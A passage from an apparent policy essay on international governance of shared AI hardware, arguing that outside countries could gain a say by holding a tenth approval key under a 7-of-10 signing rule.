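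They also argue more broadly that governments will impose some kind of oversight anyway if AI comes to seem comparable to nuclear technology, and that shared hardware could make that oversight more transparent and less one-sided. The June order supports the first claim, since the US acted under existing export law. A country outside the project is probably safer with nine governments that can restrain one another than with one, but it still has no say.

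A bloc of outside countries could have a say if it held a tenth key, much like the collective approver that Aarne and Petrie suggest for smaller states. Under a 7-of-10 rule, the bloc couldn't stop anything alone, but six founders could no longer act by themselves. They would need a seventh signature, either from the bloc or from a founder they had hoped to exclude.
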